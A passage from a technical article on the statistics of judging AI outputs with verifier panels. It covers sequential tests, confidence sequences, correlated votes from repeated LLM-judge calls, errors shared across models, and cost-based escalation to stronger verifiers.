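- if p is 0.6 or 0.4, 0.95 × ln 39 / (0.2 × ln 1.5), or about 43 verifiers;
- if p is 0.5, (ln 39 / ln 1.5)², or about 82 verifiers.

These formulas use a required lead of 9.04 votes, but an actual lead must be a whole number. Stopping at a lead of nine gives an error of 2.54% and averages of 43 and 81. Keeping the error below 2.5% requires a lead of ten, which cuts the error to 1.7% and raises the averages to 48 and 100.

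The table compares a lead of nine with a majority vote of 93 for other failure probabilities p. With a lead of nine, the chance of a wrong verdict is 1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))⁹) when p is above 0.5. By symmetry, each row also applies to a failure probability of 1 − p.

| Failure probability p | Average verifiers, lead of nine | Wrong verdicts, lead of nine | Wrong verdicts, majority of 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
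| 0.90 | 11 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.70 | 22 | 0.05% | under 0.01% |
| 0.60 | 43 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.55 | 65 | 14% | 17% |
| 0.51 | 80 | 41% | 42% |

The sequential test always ends in a verdict. It passes half of the outputs with p exactly 0.5 and fails the other half, although neither verdict is right. It limits errors only for outputs at least as far from the threshold as p₀ and p₁, so an output with p = 0.55 gets the wrong verdict one time in seven. The three-way rule limits wrong verdicts for every p, which is why it needs 194 verifiers to have an 80% chance of resolving an output with p = 0.6. A user can save many votes with the sequential test if either verdict is acceptable for outputs within the tolerance.

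Bhardwaj notes that no other test with the same error limits needs fewer observations on average than Wald's sequential test when p is p₀ or p₁. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook on newer sequential methods, says Wald's approach dispels the myth that a sequential test must be less efficient than a fixed one because it has to allow for many looks at the data.

Bhardwaj's own example is less reliable. For a required pass rate of 90%, a worsened rate of 80%, and error rates of 5% and 10%, it gives averages of 52 runs for a good agent and 34 for a bad one, but his formulas give about 54 for both. An appendix also swaps the meanings of the two boundaries, so the main text has the version to implement.

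### A limit on the number of votes

Some panels need far more than the average of 43 verifiers. When a verdict requires a lead of nine votes, 6% of panels are still undecided after 93 votes if p is 0.6, and 30% if p is 0.5. A team that can't use more than 93 verifiers needs a rule for handling outputs that are still undecided at that point.

Reporting outputs that reach the cap without a verdict as inconclusive preserves the limits on wrong verdicts, because the cap removes some verdicts but doesn't change any. The cap therefore brings back the third result, mostly for outputs near the threshold. A user with a larger budget can raise the cap to get fewer inconclusive results, but the extra verdicts at p = 0.5 will be no better than coin flips.

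The alternative is to force a decision when the votes run out. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, in a sequential test of the share of items in a population that have some property, such as being unsafe, so each observation is an item rather than a verifier's vote. They fix the pool of items in advance, and if the ratio hasn't reached either boundary by the time the pool runs out, they decide with a fallback test specified beforehand. The procedure keeps its error limits at the two chosen proportions, but as with Wald's test, those limits don't cover values in between.

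### Intervals that stay valid at every look

A confidence sequence suits users who want an interval rather than just a verdict, and who don't want to choose two failure probabilities in advance. It gives a new interval after every vote, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain p, so users can check the results as often as they like and stop for any reason.

The construction extends the fair game by giving each candidate value of p its own gambler. Each gambler starts with 1 and bets on the votes at odds that would be fair if that candidate were the true value. A candidate leaves the interval once its gambler's money reaches 20. If the candidate is the true value, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 20.

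The gambler doesn't know the true value of p, but can spread the bets evenly over all possible values. The gambler's money after n votes is then 1/(n + 1), the probability of any count when p is spread evenly, divided by the probability of k fails under the candidate. So the interval leaves out any p for which

C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) ≤ 0.05 / (n + 1)

This protection makes the intervals wider. The table shows both kinds of 95% interval when half the votes are fails.

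| Votes | Wilson, for one planned look | Confidence sequence, for any number of looks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.13 to 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.469 to 0.531 | 0.444 to 0.556 |

The confidence sequence is 1.4 times as wide as the Wilson interval after ten votes, 1.6 times after 100 and 1.8 times after 1,000. It needs about 300 votes to be as narrow as the Wilson interval is after 100. At a threshold of 0.5, a unanimous panel needs eight verifiers to reach a verdict, compared with four for Wilson and six for Clopper–Pearson. If 60% of the votes are fails, the interval excludes 0.5 after about 280 votes, compared with 97 for Wilson.

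*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated people choosing between two options at random. Over 1,000 simulations, checking constantly with ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while a test designed for any number of looks kept the rate below 5%. In the simulated school trials from *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, tests of this kind cut false positives from 37.6% to about 2%. But they were slow to find a real effect. One version detected it in 21% of studies by 200 pupils per group, 48% by 400 and 92% by 1,000. These tests used less than half of the 5% allowance for false positives, and other constructions can lose less power.

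A confidence sequence limits wrong verdicts for every p, even values very close to the threshold. But if p equals the threshold, at least 95% of panels never reach a verdict. A team that uses a confidence sequence therefore still needs a cap, and will still have inconclusive outputs.

### Sampling until the majority is settled

Developers already use early stopping to save computing time. A common way to get a more reliable answer from a language model is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, ICLR 2026) stops sampling once that majority looks settled. Each unit is one sampled answer, which can take many values instead of just pass or fail.

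After each new answer, the method calculates a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the answers so far suggest that the most common one is the model's true most frequent answer. It stops when the Bayes factor reaches a chosen level, or after 100 answers. The calculation allows for answers that haven't appeared yet. Sampling can stop after the first few answers if they agree, and continues longer if they are divided.

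The researchers tested the rule on at least 80 stored answers per problem from each of 11 models, across four sets of maths and science problems. For GPT-OSS-20B on the MATH500 problems, an average of three answers per problem was as accurate as a fixed ten, and an average of about ten was as accurate as a fixed 100. The rule cut computing by a smaller proportion than it cut the number of answers, because it saves the most answers on easy problems, where answers are often shorter.

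Accuracy is an average over all problems, so occasional wrong stops can go unnoticed if most problems are easy. The paper proves that the method finds the true majority as the required Bayes factor and the maximum number of answers both grow without limit, provided no two answers tie for first place. It does not bound the chance of stopping too early at the settings people would use. If the method reaches 100 answers without a clear leader, it returns the most frequent answer.

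*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) uses a stricter rule for the same problem. It adapts the gambler's bet to test whether the leading answer is really ahead of its nearest rival and of all the remaining answers combined. The method stops only when the winnings from both bets are large enough to limit the chance of a wrong leader to a chosen level. If it reaches the maximum number of samples first, it returns the leader but labels the result an abstention, which is effectively an inconclusive result.

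The savings were much smaller than in *Best-of-∞*. With a 10% error limit, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used an average of 9.7 samples on MATH-500 when the maximum was 10, 39.3 when it was 50, and 74.9 when it was 100. Accuracy was nearly unchanged. Part of the difference from *Best-of-∞* is the extra samples the guarantee requires, but part may come from the models. After further training that made Qwen's answers agree more often, it used 67.2 samples out of 100 instead of 74.9.

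For pass-or-fail votes, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's approximate formula for the number of samples becomes ln(1/ε)/(2δ²), where ε is the allowed error and δ is the margin from 0.5. With an allowed error of 10%, a margin of 0.1 takes about 115 votes and a margin of 0.05 takes about 460.

### Clear outputs and close ones

The table uses Wald's approximations with a threshold of 0.5 and a 2.5% error rate in each direction. The third column is for an output at the edge of the tolerance, such as p = 0.6 for a tolerance of 0.1.

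| Tolerance | Fixed panel | Average if p is at the edge of the tolerance | Average if p = 0.5 | Average if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 21 | 10 | 19 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 93 | 43 | 82 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 381 | 173 | 333 | 23 |
| 0.01 | about 9,600 | about 4,350 | about 8,400 | 114 |

Most of the saving comes from clear outputs. With a tolerance of 0.1, an output that 90% of the population would fail takes 11 verifiers instead of 93. A team that knew p was 0.9 could use a small fixed panel, but it rarely knows that before the vote. The sequential test uses a small panel for clear outputs without that knowledge.

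The total saving therefore depends on the batch. With a lead of nine, an evenly spread batch averages about 27 verifiers per output, while the mostly disputed batch from the previous section averages about 52. Both figures are well below 93, but many verdicts in the disputed batch are unreliable, as they would be with the fixed panel.

Human panels may save less, because asking people one at a time is slow. A team can ask them in groups of five or ten and check after each group, though this collects a few unnecessary votes. It should also ask verifiers in a random order and wait for each reply. If it counts votes as they come in, an early verdict will come mostly from people who answer quickly, and they may be more lenient than the rest.

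Early stopping also distorts the observed failure rate. A panel that stops when fails lead by nine is stopping while the votes lean strongly towards failure, so its failure rate overstates p on average. If the first nine verifiers all fail an output, the panel stops with a failure rate of 100%, even if a tenth of the population would have passed it. The team can report the verdict, but shouldn't report that rate as an estimate of p or put an ordinary 95% interval around it.

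The sequential test saves few verifiers near the threshold. At p = 0.5, it uses only about an eighth fewer than the fixed panel, whatever the tolerance. Halving the tolerance still roughly quadruples the number of votes needed for close outputs, but only doubles it for clear ones. To tell an output with p = 0.51 from one with p = 0.49, the sequential test needs about 4,350 verifiers on average, which is less than half the number in the fixed panel but still impractical.

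## Repeated calls to LLM judges: votes that are not independent

The formulas so far assume a new verifier for every vote, but few teams could recruit 4,350 people to judge one close output. Calling three language models 1,450 times each would produce the same number of votes cheaply, but from only three verifiers. In this section, a judge is a language model used as a verifier, m is the number of judges, and r is the number of calls to each judge about the same output.

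### What repeated calls estimate

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a judge can fail an output on one call and pass it on the next. Let q be the chance that a particular judge fails the output on any one call. Repeated calls to that judge estimate q but give no information about how other verifiers would vote.

Suppose 40% of a population of verifiers would fail an output, but the only judge on the panel fails it on 90% of calls. A hundred calls would produce about 90 fails and a 95% Wilson interval from 0.83 to 0.94, so the output would fail at a threshold of 0.5. That verdict is wrong for the population, because the interval correctly estimates only q, the judge's own fail rate. Ten thousand calls would give a much narrower interval around the same 0.9 and make the team more confident in the wrong verdict.

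An LLM judge that rates the same answer repeatedly mostly gives the same rating. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models whether candidate answers agreed with a reference answer. Each model rated 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts. On 150 of the answers, half of them right and half wrong, the correlation between two ratings of the same answer by the same model was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten ratings therefore carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put each question to an LLM judge 50 times and found that extra trials added little after about 20.

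### How many independent votes the calls are worth

For one output, let ρ be the correlation between two votes from a judge drawn at random from the population. It equals the variance of q across judges divided by p(1 − p). If every judge had the same q, ρ would be 0, and a repeated call would be as good as a call to a new judge. If every judge always repeated its first vote, ρ would be 1, and repeated calls would add nothing.

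Score each fail as 1 and each pass as 0, so that a single vote has variance p(1 − p). The average of r votes from one judge then has variance

( p(1 − p) / r ) · [ 1 + (r − 1)ρ ]

because each vote correlates with r − 1 others. Averaging over m independently drawn judges divides this by m. The average of n independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

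effective panel size = mr / ( 1 + (r − 1)ρ )

The effective panel size can never exceed m/ρ, however large r becomes. If ρ is 0.5, three judges are equivalent to at most six independent votes. One call to each judge gives an effective panel size of 3, ten calls give 5.5 and a hundred calls give 5.9. The table shows the effective panel size when a team divides 30 votes among judges in different ways.

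| Judges × calls to each | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 10.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| 6 × 5 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| 10 × 3 | 21.4 | 15.0 | 11.5 |
| 15 × 2 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| 30 × 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

Zhang and Martinez compared one model's ratings across many answers, so their correlations are not quite the ρ in this formula, which describes many judges' ratings of one answer. But if judges mostly repeat themselves and still disagree with each other about an output, ρ for that output must be high, and 0.5 may well be too low.

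### Thirty votes from three judges

Suppose a team calls each of three judges ten times and gets 24 fails out of 30. If the votes were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate would run from 0.63 to 0.90, and the output would fail at a threshold of 0.5 because the whole interval is above it. With ρ at 0.5, the effective panel size is only 5.5. At the same 80% failure rate, the interval then runs from 0.39 to 0.96, which includes the threshold, so the result is inconclusive.

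More calls to the same three judges wouldn't settle an output with 80% fails. At that rate, the interval excludes 0.5 only if the effective panel size is above 10.7, and with three judges it can't exceed six. The panel could still classify an output, but only with at least 28 fails or at least 28 passes.

Ignoring the correlation produces many false verdicts. Suppose an output has p exactly at the threshold of 0.5, and the judges' own failure probabilities follow a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, so ρ is 0.5. If the team treats the 30 votes as independent, it will reach a verdict 40% of the time, compared with 4% for 30 separate verifiers. For an output just below the threshold, about half of those verdicts would be incorrect fails. Using the effective panel size reduces the verdict rate from 40% to 5%.

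That correction requires a value for ρ, and three judges are too few to estimate it reliably. If the 24 fails divide as 10, 10 and 4 among the judges, the usual estimate of ρ (from an analysis of variance) is 0.56. If they divide as 10, 9 and 5, it is 0.31. If each judge gives eight fails, it is slightly below zero, which would make all 30 votes count in full. For the 10, 10 and 4 split, a standard 95% interval for ρ runs from about 0.18 to 0.98, though it is only a rough guide here because it was designed for continuous measurements. The 30 votes could then be worth anywhere from three to eleven independent votes, and with eleven the output would fail.

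### What more calls to one judge can add

Developers often take the majority vote of several calls to an LLM judge, hoping to make it more accurate. Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, tested this with groups of eleven votes from Llama-3.3-70B on one benchmark and from GPT-4 on another. Nearly all the votes were right on some items and nearly all were wrong on others, so the distribution of correct votes per item had two peaks. A binomial model, which assumes that every item has the same chance of a correct vote, predicts a single peak. It also predicts that larger groups will make fewer majority errors, but the actual error rate stayed about the same as the groups grew.

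This finding means that q varies between outputs and is usually close to 0 or 1, which is consistent with the binomial model of a single output. The majority vote from many calls is then usually the same as the vote from one call. Qu and colleagues got a much closer fit by combining two beta-binomial distributions, one for easy items and one for hard ones, which let the chance of a correct vote vary within each group.

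Two calls per item are enough to show how much a majority vote could help. In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) proves that a majority vote over three calls can change a judge's accuracy by at most half the rate at which two calls disagree. In one test of yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave different results on about 0.6% of items, so three votes could hardly improve its accuracy.

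Liu also gives a condition under which three votes must help. For a judge that is right more than half the time, pairs with exactly one correct call must be more than twice as common as pairs with both calls wrong. In terms of accuracy μ and the correlation between the correctness of two calls on the same item, this means

correlation < 1 − 1/(2μ)

A judge that is right 80% of the time therefore meets the condition only if its correlation is below 0.375. Because μ can't exceed 1, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 or more can never meet the condition, although voting might still help.

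Two settings that Liu tested on fresh items did meet it. Both used a very high temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, and one also reworded the question on every call. A third call raised accuracy by 3.2 and 4.7 percentage points. However, on one set of questions, raising the temperature of Llama 3.1-8B from 0.2 to 2.0 made each single call less accurate, even though it increased the gain from five votes from about zero to 2.6 points.

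### Blind spots that several models share

Adding new models removes the problem of repeated calls to one judge, but different models can still make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The correct label for each pair was the majority view of 100 human annotators. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, all nine models were wrong about 51, while independent judges would all have been wrong about fewer than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Treating the nine models as nine calls to a single judge gives

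9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 effective votes

with a ceiling of 1/0.39, or about 2.6, however many similar models join the panel. Unanimous labels were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel as a whole scored 72.0%, barely above its best member at 71.8%.

Models also make the same mistakes when they answer questions instead of judging answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

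Shared errors cause a different problem from repeated calls. If the stated population is language models and the judges are a random sample of it, one call to each still gives independent votes on a given output, and the interval for p has its usual coverage. But on the 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong, a panel of models would reach a confident verdict that correctly described how models judge those pairs but contradicted most people.

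A larger panel can let more errors through. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studies systems that generate many candidate answers, have judges accept or reject each one, and submit one of the accepted answers. If six of eight judges accept a wrong answer, a randomly chosen judge will accept it 75% of the time, but a majority of nine votes, each from a randomly chosen judge, will accept it 95% of the time. If only two of the eight accept it, the same change lowers the acceptance rate from 25% to 5%. With many candidates, extra votes lower the share of accepted answers that are right if they increase the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers.

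Iyengar checked this condition using published verdicts from eight LLM judges, choosing a judge at random for each vote. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers. Nine votes made the accepted answers less reliable on 61% of the problems, though the effect on the final score was negligible. On the GPQA science questions, nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, made accepted answers more reliable on 86% of questions, and raised the final score by up to 4.8 points. Wrong answers that fooled most of the judges were far more common on MATH-500 than on GPQA.

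Requiring a unanimous vote helps only if the judges err in different directions. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models from three companies to sort the conditions in written rules into those a fixed procedure can check, such as a deadline, and those that need judgment, such as whether a disclosure is "adequate". The study tested conditions in rules rather than AI outputs. On regulatory text, two models labelled too many conditions as checkable and two labelled too few. When all four agreed a condition was checkable, they were right 97% of the time. On rules for an AI agent that handles credit, all four leaned towards "checkable", and 7 of their 41 unanimous labels were wrong.

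Adding a fifth model didn't change which labels were unanimous on either kind of text. Repeating the question also didn't expose the errors. When Rhodes had a model extract the same facts five times, the results were about as consistent for conditions that need judgment as for checkable ones, although only 20 conditions reached this test. The 97% figure is also uncertain, because a language model supplied the reference labels for the regulatory text.

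### Experts with different standards

Human experts can also disagree in ways that repeated voting won't resolve. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health on eight five-point scales. The psychiatrists had first practised applying the scales together in a 90-minute session. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. The rest came from disagreement between the raters and measurement error.

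Much of the disagreement was systematic. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, one psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague rated 4. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only to responses that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

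If a rating of 2 counts as a fail, the stricter psychiatrist would fail most of these responses no matter how many times a team asked. For a typical response, p would then depend mainly on what share of psychiatrists hold the stricter view. One of the three on this panel did, which gives a 95% Wilson interval from 0.06 to 0.79. Rating 360 responses instead of one doesn't narrow this interval, because the same three people rated all of them.

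The verdict therefore depends on whose standard the user chooses. For a response without an explicit disclaimer, p is close to 1 among psychiatrists who follow a guideline requiring one but might be close to 0 among those who consider a referral sufficient, so an average across both groups would not describe either.

The choice of population also changes the result for the panel of three LLM judges that gave 24 fails out of 30:

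- If the population is calls to those three judges, in equal shares, p is the average of their three values of q. The 30 votes estimate it at least as precisely as independent votes would, so the output fails.
- If the population is language models in general, and the three are a random sample of it, the effective panel size is 5.5 at ρ = 0.5 and the result is inconclusive.
- If the population is licensed radiologists, the votes give no interval for p at all without separate evidence of how closely the models' verdicts follow those of radiologists.

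The first of these populations is reasonable for a company that will use exactly those three models as its quality check and only wants to predict their behavior. Lago and colleagues drew their votes from 21 model configurations, so their intervals describe those configurations. The second is hard to justify for most panels, because teams usually choose models that are popular, cheap or already available rather than choosing at random.

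### Remedies and their limits

Using judges from different model families makes their votes only somewhat more independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured how errors correlated among 21 judge configurations that checked product labels for online shops. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those averages, adding a second judge from the same family would raise the effective panel size from 1 to 1.31, while adding one from another family would raise it to 1.49. All 21 judges together were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel outperformed every individual judge. Hossain and colleagues also found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

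Votes may not be independent even when they come from different kinds of judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with "decision models", another type of automated judge, from two vendors. The LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Shared training habits could explain this, but so could unstated conventions in the human labels, and the data can't distinguish the two.

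Spreading the calls over more judges is the most dependable way to raise the effective panel size for a population of judges. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the number of correlated judgments from one group that would match a given number of independent ones, n₀. The same calculation for m judges gives

calls per judge = n₀(1 − ρ) / (m − n₀ρ)

An output with p = 0.7 needs 47 independent verifiers for an 80% chance of a verdict at a threshold of 0.5. With ρ at 0.5, a team could use 47 judges once each, or 36 judges twice each, for 72 calls. With 24 judges, it would need 47 calls to each, or 1,128 in all. With 23 judges, no number of calls is enough, because repeated calls can't provide the equivalent of more than 46 independent verifiers. Few teams have access to even 23 distinct models, and many of those models would share blind spots.

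To find out how correlated its judges are, a team can test them on outputs with known answers. Two calls per judge show how often a judge changes its vote. If d is the chance that two calls to the same judge disagree about an output, then

ρ = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p))

For an output with p = 0.8, ρ is 0.5 if the disagreement rate is 16% and 0.84 if it is 5%. Outputs with known answers also show how often different judges are wrong together, which can't be measured without those answers.

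These measurements may not carry over to new outputs. In Rhodes's study, GPT-4o was the least likely to label regulatory conditions as checkable and the most likely to wrongly label credit rules as checkable. A test set should therefore resemble the outputs the panel will judge, including the difficult ones. Using many test outputs gives a steadier average for ρ, but if the same three judges supply every vote, one unusually strict judge will still distort the estimate.

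Teams without known answers can estimate the correlation between a judge's repeated ratings, but they need a model that allows for it. Zhang and Martinez show that estimating a judge's error rates and this correlation together generally requires at least five ratings per item. When they assumed independent ratings, their nominal 95% intervals for how often a judge accepts wrong answers missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings. A beta-binomial model raised coverage to 90% on the balanced set. But the model can't identify which items a judge got wrong if the judge accepts right and wrong answers at similar rates.

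More detailed instructions can make judges agree without making them much more accurate. Rhodes added a decision procedure and worked examples to the prompt, which turned 71 disputed conditions into unanimous ones. The newly unanimous labels were right 58% of the time, compared with 89% for labels that were already unanimous.

An interval can also treat each judge as a cluster, so that a team doesn't have to choose ρ. The team calculates each judge's failure rate, takes the average of the m rates, and goes a multiple t of the standard error in each direction:

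average rate ± t · s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the judges' rates, and t comes from the t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which accounts for the uncertainty in s. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses the same t distribution for repeated runs of programming tasks, with each task as a cluster.

For three judges, t is 4.30 instead of 1.96. If they fail the output 10, 10 and 4 times out of ten calls each, the interval is 0.8 ± 0.86, which includes every possible value of p. If all three fail it eight times out of ten, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, a defect the Wald interval also has when votes are unanimous. With ten judges making ten calls each, an average failure rate of 80% and a typical spread for ρ = 0.5 would give an interval from about 0.59 to 1, and the output would fail. A team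 limited to three judges should leave a split result like 24 out of 30 inconclusive, or use a stronger verifier, rather than call the same three again.

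## Weak and strong verification: what to do with inconclusive outputs

When a panel leaves an output inconclusive and more votes would add little, a team can use a better verifier, such as a specialist. Specialists are expensive, so the team needs a rule for when to call one. It also needs to decide how much to spend on the panel before calling a specialist, and what to do with an output if no better verifier is available.

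### When to pay for a better check

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies systems with two verifiers. A weak verifier, such as a language model, gives each response a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be right. A strong verifier, such as a human expert, decides whether it is right. A policy uses the single weak score, rather than a panel's votes, to choose whether to accept the response, reject it, or defer to the strong verifier and follow its verdict.

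The paper judges a policy by three numbers:

- the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong responses that the policy accepts without a strong check;
- the false rejection rate, which is the share of right responses that it rejects without a strong check;
- the share of all responses that it sends to the strong verifier.

Suppose the weak scores are calibrated, so that 80% of responses with a score of 0.8 are right, and likewise for other scores. Let a strong check cost 1, accepting a wrong response cost A, and rejecting a right one cost R. For a response with score w, the expected cost is A(1 − w) for accepting, R·w for rejecting and 1 for deferring. Accepting gets cheaper as the score rises and rejecting gets more expensive, while the cost of deferring stays the same. The cheapest policy therefore has two thresholds:

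reject if w < 1/R, accept if w > 1 − 1/A, otherwise defer

If accepting a wrong response is as bad as running 20 strong checks, and rejecting a right one is as bad as running five, the policy rejects responses that score below 0.2, accepts those above 0.95 and sends the rest for a strong check. If each mistake is less bad than running two strong checks, a strong check isn't worthwhile at any score.

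To be useful, a weak verifier has to be calibrated and also sharp, meaning that its scores are often close to 0 or 1. If 70% of responses are right, a verifier that gives every response 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish right responses from wrong ones.

### Adjusting the thresholds as responses arrive

Real weak verifiers are rarely calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns the thresholds from the strong verifier's verdicts. The user sets a target for each error rate. With a 10% target for false acceptances and a step size of 0.01, the acceptance threshold rises by 0.009 when a strong check finds a wrong response that scored above it, and falls by 0.001 when the wrong response scored below it. These movements balance when one wrong response in ten scores above the threshold. Right responses move the rejection threshold in the same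 way.

The policy also sends a small random share of its confident decisions to the strong verifier, because without checks on the responses it accepts, it couldn't detect that its threshold was too low. If that share is one in ten, each of these checks moves the threshold ten times as far, to make up for the nine decisions that weren't checked.

For any responses and any weak verifier, the algorithm keeps both error rates below their targets plus a slack term. The slack can be large. With a step size of 0.05, random checks on 10% of confident decisions, and 95% confidence, it is 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong responses and 3 points after 100,000.

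In the experiments, the error rates settled close to their targets much sooner than the guarantee requires, although the researchers chose the step sizes and starting thresholds separately for each task. On small Sudoku puzzles, where a language model proposed one digit at a time, checking every move with the strong verifier solved 44.2% of puzzles and took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. Using only the weak verifier solved 33.6%. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle when both error targets were 1%, and 39.0% with 1.24 checks when both were 10%.

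The saving was smaller on the hardest maths problems, where the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with two strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks. The weak scores there were less sharp, so more responses fell between the thresholds. In both tasks the strong verifier had the correct answers. Mistakes by a human specialist, who wouldn't have them, would add to the error rates.

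Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, ran the same algorithm with two much smaller weak verifiers. With a target of 20%, it accepted between 26% and 84% of wrong responses across four sets of problems. On one set, the weak verifiers gave wrong answers an average score of about 0.83. The test streams had at most 3,000 responses, so the slack may be large enough to cover these misses, but the results would still fall short of what a user who set a 20% target wanted.

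Their own method learns which of the two weak verifiers to call for each response, and it kept false acceptances between 14% and 20%. Unlike the original algorithm, it also uses the agreement among five answers to the same question, so comparing the two methods doesn't show how much the choice of verifier contributed.

### Deferral and inconclusive results

A deferral and an inconclusive result reflect different kinds of doubt. Costs set the edges of the deferral zone, which are 0.2 and 0.95 in the example above. A sharper weak verifier leaves fewer responses inside the zone but doesn't move its edges. The inconclusive zone is a band of observed failure rates around the threshold, τ, that narrows as verifiers are added. With τ at 0.5 and a 95% Wilson interval, it extends 0.31 on either side of τ for ten verifiers and 0.10 for 100.

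A strong check always ends a deferral, because the policy treats the strong verifier's verdict as the truth, but doubt about an inconclusive output may remain. The failure probability, p, describes a whole population of verifiers, and one specialist's opinion is little evidence of how that population would vote. A team that calls a specialist chooses to act on the specialist's standard rather than the population's.

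A team can also treat the panel's vote as a weak score. To do this, it sends a sample of past outputs to a specialist and records how often the specialist fails outputs with each vote count. Suppose the specialist failed 97% of the sampled outputs that seven of ten verifiers had failed. A new output with seven fails is still inconclusive about p, but the team has good grounds for rejecting it without another check. The same records might show that the specialist failed a fifth of the outputs that all ten verifiers had passed, which the team couldn't have learned from the votes alone.

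### The cheapest panel

A larger panel leaves fewer outputs to escalate but costs more. Let c be the cost of one verifier's vote and h the cost of an unresolved output, such as a specialist's fee or the loss from a delay. In a large batch, the inconclusive share falls roughly as a/√n, where a depends on the confidence level, the threshold and how many outputs are close to it. The expected cost per output is then

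c·n + h·a/√n

Setting the derivative to zero gives c = (a·h/2)·n^(−3/2), so the cheapest panel has

n = (a·h / 2c)^(2/3)

For an evenly spread batch with a threshold of 0.5 and a 95% interval, a is 1.96. The cheapest panel has about 21 verifiers if an unresolved output costs as much as 100 votes, and about 99 if it costs as much as 1,000. A tenfold rise in this cost, h, makes the cheapest panel only 4.6 times as large. With that panel, the team spends twice as much on unresolved outputs as on votes, so a batch with no inconclusive outputs usually means the team overspent on votes.

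The table checks the formula against exact inconclusive shares for the Wilson interval.

| Verifiers per output | Inconclusive share | Total cost if h = 100c | Total cost if h = 1,000c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 64c | 604c |
| 16 | 41% | 57c | 428c |
| 21 | 36% | 57c | 385c |
| 50 | 25% | 75c | 305c |
| 84 | 20% | 104c | 284c |
| 99 | 20% | 119c | 299c |
| 104 | 18% | 122c | 285c |

The formula works well at h = 100c, where panels of 16 and 21 verifiers tie for the lowest cost. At h = 1,000c, a panel of 84 has the lowest cost, and the recommended 99 verifiers cost 5% more. The exact cost jumps up and down as the panel grows because votes are whole numbers. But the curve is flat near its minimum, so a team that can only guess h to within a factor of two will still choose a reasonable panel.

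The approximation fails when leaving an output unresolved costs little. At h = 10c, it gives a panel of four or five verifiers at a total cost of nearly 14c, more than the 10c cost of leaving every output unresolved. With the exact shares, a panel of four only breaks even. Hajihashemi and Shen set the cost of their weak verifiers at a tenth and a fifth of a strong check's. At those costs, a panel saves nothing on an evenly spread batch, and the team should send everything to the strong verifier or use a single calibrated score. If nearly all the outputs are clear, though, four verifiers would leave only 15% inconclusive and reduce the total cost to 5.5c.

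It also fails when most outputs are close to the threshold. For the mostly disputed batch described earlier, a is 6.9, and at h = 100c the formula recommends 49 verifiers. The approximate share left unresolved is 98%, which brings the total to about 148c, again more than the cost of leaving everything unresolved. The exact minimum is a panel of four, which costs 88c, but a fifth of its verdicts would be wrong.

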